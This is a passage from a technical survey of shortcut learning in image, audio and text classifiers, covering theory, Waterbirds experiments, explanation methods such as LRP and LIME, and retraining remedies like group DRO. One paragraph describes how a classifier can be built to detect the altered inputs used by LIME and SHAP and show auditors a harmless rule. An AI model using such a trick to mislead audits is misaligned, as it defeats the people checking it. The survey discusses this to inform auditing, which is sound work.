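In images, larger features can be more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They also trained networks on bird photos whose backgrounds usually matched the kind of bird. The networks made fewer mistakes on birds with mismatched backgrounds when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. Backgrounds may so often become shortcuts partly because they usually cover more of a photo than the animal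 does.

Hermann and colleagues also proved, with several approximations, that availability biases a network with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) but not a purely linear one. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that linear networks favour shortcuts too, if the examples within each group vary. The earlier proof had assumed that they hardly vary at all. In the simplest case that Lim and colleagues analyse, the groups have perpendicular centres at distance $m$ from zero, and the trained network gives group $k$'s direction a weight of size

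$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k m}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k m^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the group's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within groups. In the wolf collection, wolves on snow make up 47.5% of the photos and wolves without snow 2.5%. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, their weights are 0.32 and 0.02. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, they are 0.98 and 0.71. When photos within a group are nearly identical, even a small group gets a substantial weight, but real photos vary a great deal. This imbalance remains after training has finished, so it is not just a matter of which feature the network learns first.

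### A proof for a two-layer network

Much of this theory treats networks as linear or nearly linear, which leaves out how real networks build features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a nonlinear network through ordinary training. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are the same. This is the exclusive-or function. Neither number says anything about the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious cue. It equals the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples and contradicts it in the rest. The other numbers are random.

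The network has $p$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

Training adjusts both layers at once in small steps, with fresh examples at each step. Four units would be enough to compute exclusive-or. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how strongly each unit's weights point towards $x_3$ and towards the signal, which is the combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that the unit would need. They divide training into three phases. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta$ is the size of the initial random weights.

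| Phase | Approximate number of steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\,\eta$ | Each unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight $a_j$ |
| Ib | $\log\log d\,/\,\eta$ | The weights on $x_3$ grow exponentially and come to determine the answers |
| II | $\bigl(\log d/\log\log d + \log(1/\theta)\bigr)/\eta$ | The weights on $x_3$ grow more slowly, and the signal stays small |

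In the first phase, a unit with a positive output weight raises the score whenever it is active. It helps most if it is active when $x_3$ is +1, because the label is then usually +1 too, so training increases its weight on $x_3$. Once the two weights have the same sign, increasing either one makes the other grow faster. The signal also grows exponentially in phase Ib, but the term that starts its growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, because a unit with random weights is barely sensitive to the combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

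In phase II the network becomes confident. If $w$ is a unit's weight on $x_3$ and $\bar\gamma$ is the average size of the score that $x_3$ produces, each step changes $w$ by roughly

$$\eta\, w \left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right)$$

The bracket is close to one half at first and shrinks as $\bar\gamma$ grows. The main term in the signal's growth now includes a factor of $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, which is about 0.05 when $\bar\gamma$ is 3. This is gradient starvation again, but in a network that has to learn the intended feature rather than start with it.

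Under the theorem, as $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where $x_3$ matches the label and to 0% on the exceptions. This result holds after about as much training as the same kind of network would need to learn exclusive-or without the cue.

The main assumption is that exceptions are very rare. Their share $\lambda$ must be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so it tends to zero as the inputs get longer. The proof also needs small initial weights, large batches and correct labels. The proof describes the network at one point in training, so it does not rule out the network learning the signal later.

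With a fixed share of exceptions, later learning seems likely. In simulations with 100 inputs and a larger $\lambda$, the weights on $x_3$ grew, then shrank, and several units picked up the signal after about 500 steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for an idealised single unit. Its signal grows at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and eventually overtakes the cue. The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the force left over in the wolf calculation, which was 0.095 for $\lambda = 0.05$. If the signal starts at 0.01, overtaking takes nearly five times as long with one exception in a hundred as with one in ten, and about 32 times as long with one in a thousand.

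The networks that did learn the signal also kept the cue, with some units responding to the signal and others to the cue. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already observed this division in *Complexity Matters*. A new last layer could therefore raise the weights of the signal units and lower those of the cue units.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports a similar order of learning on coloured digits, with colour first and shape later. Its theory treats training examples as players that pull the network towards one feature or the other. The theory predicts that steps calculated from the whole training set favour the shortcut, while steps from small random batches favour the intended feature. In the paper's experiments, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. However, the theory assumes that the network already has a separate part for each feature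 early in training, so it cannot explain whether a network learns the intended feature at all.

### Waterbirds and the last layer

Much of the evidence for the second account comes from Waterbirds, a dataset by Sagawa and colleagues that combines birds from the CUB photo collection with backgrounds from Places. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, so 95% of each kind is on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes, each kind of bird is split equally between land and water. Some birds are mislabeled, so small differences between high scores mean little.

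Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first checked what a network learns from ordinary training on such photos. They took ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on several versions of Waterbirds, and tested them on birds with either ordinary or plain grey backgrounds.

| Birds on the matching background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
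|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| None (all on grey) | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could recognise the birds once the background was removed. It had therefore learned to use the bird to some extent, although the background alone would have been enough to fit its training labels. In the last row, a network trained on grey backgrounds, which had no background shortcut to learn, did about as badly on ordinary backgrounds as the network trained on the standard 95% version. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently confuse a network without any spurious correlation, which complicates the usual reading of worst-group accuracy.

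Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the learned features and replaced only the last layer, a method called last-layer retraining or deep feature reweighting. They trained the whole network as usual on the unbalanced training set, then froze every layer except the last. In place of the last layer, they fitted a logistic regression on the frozen features, using validation photos with equal numbers from each group. They kept all photos from the smallest group and randomly selected the same number from each of the others. They repeated the selection and fitting ten times and averaged the weights.

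They did the same for three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI (MNLI), sentence pairs containing words such as "never" are more often labelled as contradictions. In CivilComments, comments that mention particular groups of people are more often labelled as toxic.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
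|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the network stops using a cue that helps on most examples. On Waterbirds, the new last layer did slightly better than group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training photo.

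Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether group DRO learns better features or only weights features better. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst group and group DRO reached 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced photos, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. The gain from group DRO on this dataset therefore came almost entirely from the weighting.

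Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer does not help if the held-out photos have the same imbalance between groups as the training data. They had expected part of the benefit to come from using photos the network had not seen before, but their experiments did not support this. The frozen features allow either answer for a waterbird on land, and balanced photos teach the new last layer to rely on the bird.

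### What decides the outcome

The Waterbirds results don't contradict those of Shah and colleagues, because the conditions were different. Ordinary training on Waterbirds starts from a network that has already learned to recognise birds and other objects in ImageNet. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, this makes the intended feature highly available from the start. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affected how much a new last layer could recover.

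Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without that advantage, on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half of each picture showed a 0 or a 1. The lower half, the intended feature, showed a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the upper half matched every training label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles. When the upper half matched 99% or 95% of the labels, a new last layer recovered nearly full accuracy in all three.

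So a network can represent a feature even when its answers ignore it completely, and the experiments of Shah and colleagues measured only the answers. A network seems to fail to learn the intended feature when exceptions to the shortcut are absent or extremely rare, the feature is much harder to extract than the shortcut, and the network would have to learn it from scratch. If the training set contains some exceptions, or the network has had suitable pretraining, it more likely represents the feature but doesn't use it. Real datasets usually contain a few exceptions, which makes this second outcome more likely, but their number matters less if the network memorises them. This seems to have happened in the artificial dataset of Shah and colleagues in which the simple feature was right 95% of the time. The networks got at least 98% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones,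 and they still ignored the complex features.

The original wolf classifier was trained in conditions that made it hard to learn the difference between wolves and huskies. It had only 20 photos, with snow behind every wolf and no husky, and it used only simple features from an early stage of Inception. It was already a new last layer on a frozen network, so refitting that layer to photos with snow equally common behind both animals might not have taught it to tell them apart.

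Success with a new last layer does not prove that the biased training taught the intended feature, since the network may already have had it. An experiment could separate the two accounts by training copies of one network on the same task, some from random weights and some from pretrained ones, with the share of exceptions ranging from zero to perhaps 10%. At intervals, the experimenter would freeze each copy, fit a new last layer to balanced data and measure worst-group accuracy. The experimenter would also take this measurement on two comparison networks, one not yet trained on the task and one trained equally long on pictures without the shortcut. If the shortcut crowds out the intended feature, the biased network's accuracy should stay close to the untrained network's. If the problem is only the weighting, the biased network should improve as fast as the one trained without the shortcut,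 even while its original last layer keeps failing on the exceptions. Later improvement would fit the simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which the shortcut delays learning of the intended feature but does not prevent it.

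## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected

Fitting a new last layer to balanced photos corrects a shortcut only if someone knows what to balance. Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods, and all but one require someone to find the cue first, because each example needs a label for the cue as well as the class. In the wolf study, 25 of 27 students named the snow or background after seeing explanations, but they had also seen two of the model's mistakes that pointed to it. A developer whose model makes few mistakes on its test gets no such hint.

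### The copyright tag

The best-known discovery of this kind comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos that researchers had used as a benchmark for years. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compares a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small patches of a photo into a linear classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photos of horses above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. In heat maps that colour each pixel by its contribution to the answer, the network's evidence was on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly in the bottom left corner, where a closer look revealed a copyright tag.

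The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Unlike LIME, this method uses the classifier's internal workings. It starts with the score for a class and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}} R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to it. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from its two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. At the end, the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

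Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the finding by editing photos. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photos. When they removed the tag from one of these, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's score barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". The case shows that heat maps can reveal an unsuspected cue, but the classifier that relied on the tag was not a deep network.

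Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to group them, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks the heat maps for a class to a common size and links each to those most like it. If $W$ is the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links, the method calculates the eigenvalues of

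$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually touch, so the sign of them is a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's maps fell into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding scenery in another, and on the tag in the last two, which came from upright and wide photos respectively.

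By then the tag was already known, so this only confirmed that the grouping worked. But the grouping also revealed a new shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded each photo by repeating its border pixels, which gave many aeroplane photos strips of plain blue sky. Before the grouping, Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used these strips. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence than the tag, because the model was a deep network and nobody had planted or suspected the cue.

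### Models trained without class labels

Many current models first learn a general representation of pictures without class labels, and developers then train small classifiers on it. A shortcut in the representation can affect all of those classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts with a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two pictures as similar. The work appeared in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

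One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which had learned from a very large collection of medical images. Kauffmann and colleagues fitted a classifier for COVID-19 to its representation, using chest X-rays from two sources. The classifier's accuracies on positive and negative X-rays averaged 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative X-rays from the source that supplied all the positive ones. The heat maps showed that the similarity between positive X-rays came from writing on the images. Kauffmann and colleagues could find this without knowing the label or source of each X-ray, both of which are needed to break down accuracy by source.

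They found similar cues in general image models. CLIP matched photos of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Its accuracy at classifying types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the logo was added to every photo. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched photos of fish by the people in them. On a balanced set in which every photo contained a person, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. These losses are modest, and the logo shortcut was not entirely unsuspected, because other researchers had already reported it in models trained with labels.

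### Five planted sounds

Discoveries like these show only the cues a method found, so researchers have to plant cues themselves to measure how many it misses. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, planted cues for classifiers of five kinds of sound. They trained one classifier on recordings in which laughter accompanied all the applause and no other class, and another on recordings without laughter. They repeated this for four more pairs of sounds.

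The first step of the method resembles LIME. It silences random 0.1-second segments of a recording, measures how the classifier's output changes, and keeps the most influential 10% of the recording. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each class, a language model condenses each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts. A concept is kept only if at least three of the six models share it.

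Bolaños and colleagues tested each classifier on recordings with and without the planted sound to find out which sounds the classifiers had learned to use. Each score is the average of the classifier's recall (the share of recordings it labels correctly) on the class in question and its recall on the other classes.

| Class and planted sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | Relevant concept found |
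|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Four of the drops are statistically significant. The method clearly identified three of those four cues, but its description of the fourth, the wind, was too vague for a reader to recognise the cue without listening to the recordings. It did not flag the clock, which the classifier had not learned to use. With only four learned shortcuts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

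Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted only planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the concepts also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Many of the recordings did contain crowds, but "explosion" was a wrong description of the applause. A developer who did not know which sound to expect would have had to investigate all three.

### What LIME can miss

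Greying out patches cannot isolate a cue that covers the whole photo, such as the sepia tint mentioned earlier. A linear model may also fail to fit the classifier even close to the photo being explained, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper.

An invented example shows how a linear model could hide snow. Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" with certainty whenever any snow is visible, and the snow fills $n$ patches. Greying out one of them matters only if all the others are grey too. With the weighting from the earlier three-patch example, the weight of each snow patch is

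$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{n-1}$$

This is 0.33 for two patches but only 0.012 for five, although the snow alone determines the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest checking how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In this example the squared error would be tiny, because some snow is still visible in copies that carry more than 99% of the weight. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a search that removes one small piece of the picture at a time, which would have the same difficulty with snow.

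LIME's explanations can also vary between runs because it samples the altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust" to this noise, but the effect depends on how many patches share the evidence. Suppose LIME uses 1,000 copies and the linear model's output typically differs from the classifier's probability by 0.2. Each patch's weight then varies by roughly 0.01 between runs. Four snow patches with weights of 0.2 would rank highest every time. If 200 patches shared the same total evenly, each would have a weight of 0.004, and their order would be mostly chance.

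*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) shows how a developer can design a classifier to mislead LIME and SHAP, another method that relies on altered copies of an input. These copies differ from real inputs, so the classifier can apply a harmless rule to them and its real rule to everything else. A wolf classifier, for example, might go by the snow in ordinary photos and by the animal whenever part of the picture is grey. The trick worked on data from criminal justice and credit scoring, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. Honest developers have no reason to build such a classifier, but an auditor cannot treat a harmless explanation as proof that the model is sound.

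### A test in which people did not know the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the question directly. They trained networks to estimate the maturity of bones from X-rays of hands, to assess X-rays of knees, and to recognise breeds of dog. In some training sets they added a cue to every picture of one class. It was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and measured

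$$P\bigl(f(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

where $f$ gives the network's answer, $x_{\text{cue}}$ is picture $x$ with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that the cue accompanied in training. If 180 of 200 pictures switch to class $j$, the score is 0.9. They called a network flawed if it scored above 0.85, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for all the cues and classes.

The researchers then compared heat maps from four methods, not including LIME, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For bone X-rays with the tag, the flawed network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. So the maps highlight a visible cue if the picture contains it. But maps from the clean network, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same comparison. Someone who saw only those maps might have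 suspected a shortcut that did not exist. The methods were unreliable for the blur even when the researchers knew to look for it.

A developer who does not know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. On such bone X-rays, the similarity between the flawed and clean networks' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. But on their scale, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so for three methods the maps did differ. A developer with only one network, however, has no clean one to compare it with, and the maps of two clean networks might differ just as much.

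They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A random half were told beforehand about possible spurious cues. The explanations included heat maps, a list of the training photos that most influenced an answer, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user illustrates with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

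| What participants saw | Clean model, not told of cues | Flawed model, not told | Clean model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led participants who had not heard about the cues to clearly reject the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore call the methods ineffective. That seems slightly too harsh for heat maps and TCAV, because with these explanations the flawed model's median rating was one point below the clean model's, while with predictions alone the two ratings were the same. But a rating of 3 indicates mild doubt and doesn't show that the participant had found the cue. The list of training photos lowered both models' ratings equally, so it gave no useful warning about the flawed one.

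Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three cues added to pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it was flawed. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 71 to 89% of the time, depending on the cue and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. People could not perceive many of the signs it used.

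This shows that the information is there, but a developer may not be able to use it. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same cue it later had to detect, so the cue was, in an important sense, already known. A developer with a single suspicious network has no such collection.

### Whether an explanation can be both faithful and meaningful

Ilyas and colleagues argue more generally that we cannot expect explanations to be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict a label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A picture of these patterns would look like noise, so an explanation that showed something recognisable would leave out what the model used. LIME could easily produce such an explanation. If a classifier recognised dogs by an invisible texture in the fur of the head,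 LIME would mark the head, and a user might conclude that the classifier had learned the head's shape.

The argument is convincing for explanations that mark parts of a picture, but too strong for explanations in general, because people can understand a cue that they cannot see. Kauffmann and colleagues give the example of a simple detector that finds factory defects by comparing each photo with photos of sound products. Ordinary heat maps mostly marked the defect, but also parts of the background for no apparent reason. The researchers broke the explanation down by level of detail and found that much of the background's influence came from very fine detail. When they switched to software that smooths such detail away as it shrinks the photos, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

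In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined the traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in a photo. They re-saved the ImageNet training photos with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned each class one combination, and varied how often a photo got the combination for its class. The stronger the link, the more accurately a simple classifier could read the JPEG settings from the trained network's representation, and the more recognition was disturbed when photos of the wrong classes shared a test photo's settings. Stojnić and colleagues had to think of compression before they could test for it. People can't see the difference in the photos, though most would understand the claim that a network uses compression to recognise animals.

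### Explanations and direct tests

A direct test changes the suspected cue and records whether the model's answer changes. Examples include cutting out the copyright tag and swapping the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues tested directly which networks had learned the cue by adding it to pictures. Bolaños and colleagues instead compared scores on different recordings, some with the planted sound and some without, so other differences between the recordings may have contributed to the drops in score.

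| Method | What someone needs beforehand | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map of one picture | A picture that contains the cue | Where the evidence seems to lie |
| Groups of heat maps | Many pictures, with the cue in similar places | That the model handles some pictures differently from others |
| TCAV | The suspected cue and example pictures of it | Whether the answer is sensitive to the cue |
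| Accuracy with and without the cue | The suspected cue and a way to sort pictures by it | A difference in accuracy, which may have other causes |
| Removing, adding or swapping the cue | The suspected cue and a way to edit only that | That the cue changes the answer |

Direct tests provide stronger evidence than explanations, but researchers must already know what to test. Editing images can also mislead because a clumsy edit leaves artifacts, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped random patches of the same size for comparison. Explanations require less prior knowledge, but someone still has to notice the cue in them and then confirm that the model uses it.

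Some recent methods automate the search for possible shortcuts. *SpurLens* (2025), which examines language models that accept pictures, starts with a list of objects that might serve as cues for a class. An object detector ranks photos by how clearly each object appears, and the method compares the model's accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. According to *SpurLens*, earlier inspection by people had found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes. Those classes may have none, or people may have missed them. However, the method can find only cues that are on the list and that an object detector can recognize, which excludes cues such as a JPEG setting. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for cues using only a classifier's output probabilities and describes them in words. For the class "daisy", it found that the classifier focused on background plants rather than on the flower.

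### Searching a network's internal features

Another approach is to list the features inside the network and look for ones that it should not be using. Researchers usually get the list from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild a layer's output from a few active features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that these tools may be worse than simpler ones for acting on a concept that someone has already named, but argue that they are still valuable for finding unknown concepts, including spurious correlations, because nobody has to specify the concept in advance.

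Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried this with a related tool on vision transformers. To check that its features mattered, they switched off the ten it ranked most important for a class. CLIP's average accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes fell from 60% to 22%, while switching off randomly chosen features did not lower it. They then searched for features that strongly influenced a class but rarely appeared in photos of it. The results included graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

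Both cues matched earlier findings, so they support the method but were not new discoveries. A person also still had to interpret the features. The search rule can miss common shortcuts, because it classifies an influential feature as spurious if it is rare in photos of the class and as causal if it is common. If snow appears behind 95% of the wolves, the rule will classify it as causal. Chen and colleagues combined three photo collections to reduce such bias, but this helps only if the cue is less common in the combined photos.

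*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026) uses an AI model to interpret features from chest X-rays. The classifier under study is meant to detect pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung. For each feature, the AI model receives a row of X-rays with the relevant patches marked, and scores the feature from 0 (clear evidence of the condition) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue). Its instructions list chest drains, pacemakers, image borders and printed text as examples of spurious cues. The search for features does not need that list, but deciding which features are shortcuts still depends on medical knowledge that people supply beforehand.

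## Whether training can remove the reliance

Once someone has identified a shortcut, a developer can try to train a network that doesn't use it. The methods differ mainly in how much the developer must know. Some need a group label for every training photo, while others need labels for a few hundred photos, or only a record of which photos came from the same source. Adversarial training, the main remedy for errors like mistaking the turtle for a rifle, requires the developer to specify the changes an attacker can make.

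### When every photo has a group label

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_w \; \max_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{k \in g} -\ln p_w(y_k \mid x_k)$$

$G$ is the set of groups, such as the four combinations of animal and ground, and $n_g$ is the number of training photos in group $g$. In the wolf collection, the snow rule has a lower average loss than the animal rule, 0.20 against 0.33. But the snow rule's loss is 3.00 for huskies on snow, while the animal rule has a loss of 0.33 in every group, so group DRO favours the animal rule. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each photo's influence on training by its group's weight.

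The new objective did not help much by itself. With the usual settings, a ResNet-50 memorised almost every training photo, so the loss was close to zero in all groups and group DRO had little left to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy on test photos was 41.1% with either objective. Group DRO worked only when Sagawa and colleagues combined it with strong regularisation, a term for techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With a heavy penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds. The same penalty lowered the figure for ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%, because when a network can't fit every photo, minimising the average loss favours common photos over rare ones.

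Small groups are also easier to memorise than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

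Rebalancing the data is simpler. If we keep 25 photos from each group of the wolf collection, half the animals of each kind stand on snow, so snow no longer predicts the animal. This discards 900 of the 1,000 photos. On Waterbirds, the same procedure keeps 224 of 4,795. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues nevertheless found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that this subsampling did about as well as group DRO on three of four benchmarks, and each pass through the data took about an eighth of the time.

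The alternative, called reweighting, is to keep every photo and draw the rare ones more often. The network then sees the same few photos repeatedly and may memorise them. In a toy problem with 1,200 irrelevant features, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting worked only if they stopped training at the right moment.

### When the training photos have no group labels

Labelling every training photo by group is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid it by using a first network's mistakes as a rough guide to the rare groups. They train this network briefly in the ordinary way and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set $E$. They then train a second network with the loss

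$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\lambda$ is the number of times each mistake counts. If the first network learns the snow rule, $E$ contains the 25 wolves without snow and the 25 huskies on snow. With $\lambda = 19$, each set counts as 475 photos and the four groups are balanced, although nobody has labelled the ground. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and $E$ is empty.

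Real error sets don't perfectly isolate the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the error set. That was still far above their 1.2% share of the training set. When Liu and colleagues replaced every photo in the error set with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, so the mix of groups mattered rather than the particular photos.

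The next table gives worst-group accuracies from both studies. The benchmarks are the same four on which Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining.

| Study and training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: ordinary | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
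| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues: ordinary | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighted groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues report that Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. In a later study by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1% over the four benchmarks, against 73.5% for ordinary training. Most of the disagreement comes from the results for ordinary training, which reached 47.2% on CelebA in the first study and 79.7% in the later one, a larger difference than most remedies produce. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, including ordinary training, which may account for much of the difference. Group DRO has a clear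 lead on MultiNLI in both studies.

Both studies used group labels to choose the settings and when to stop training. When Liu and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that every method lost 10 to 24 points. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing between finished models than for training them. Relatively few labels may be enough to make that choice. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice did as well with 119 labelled validation photos as with the full validation set, though accuracy dropped by about ten points with half as many.

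### When the data come from several environments

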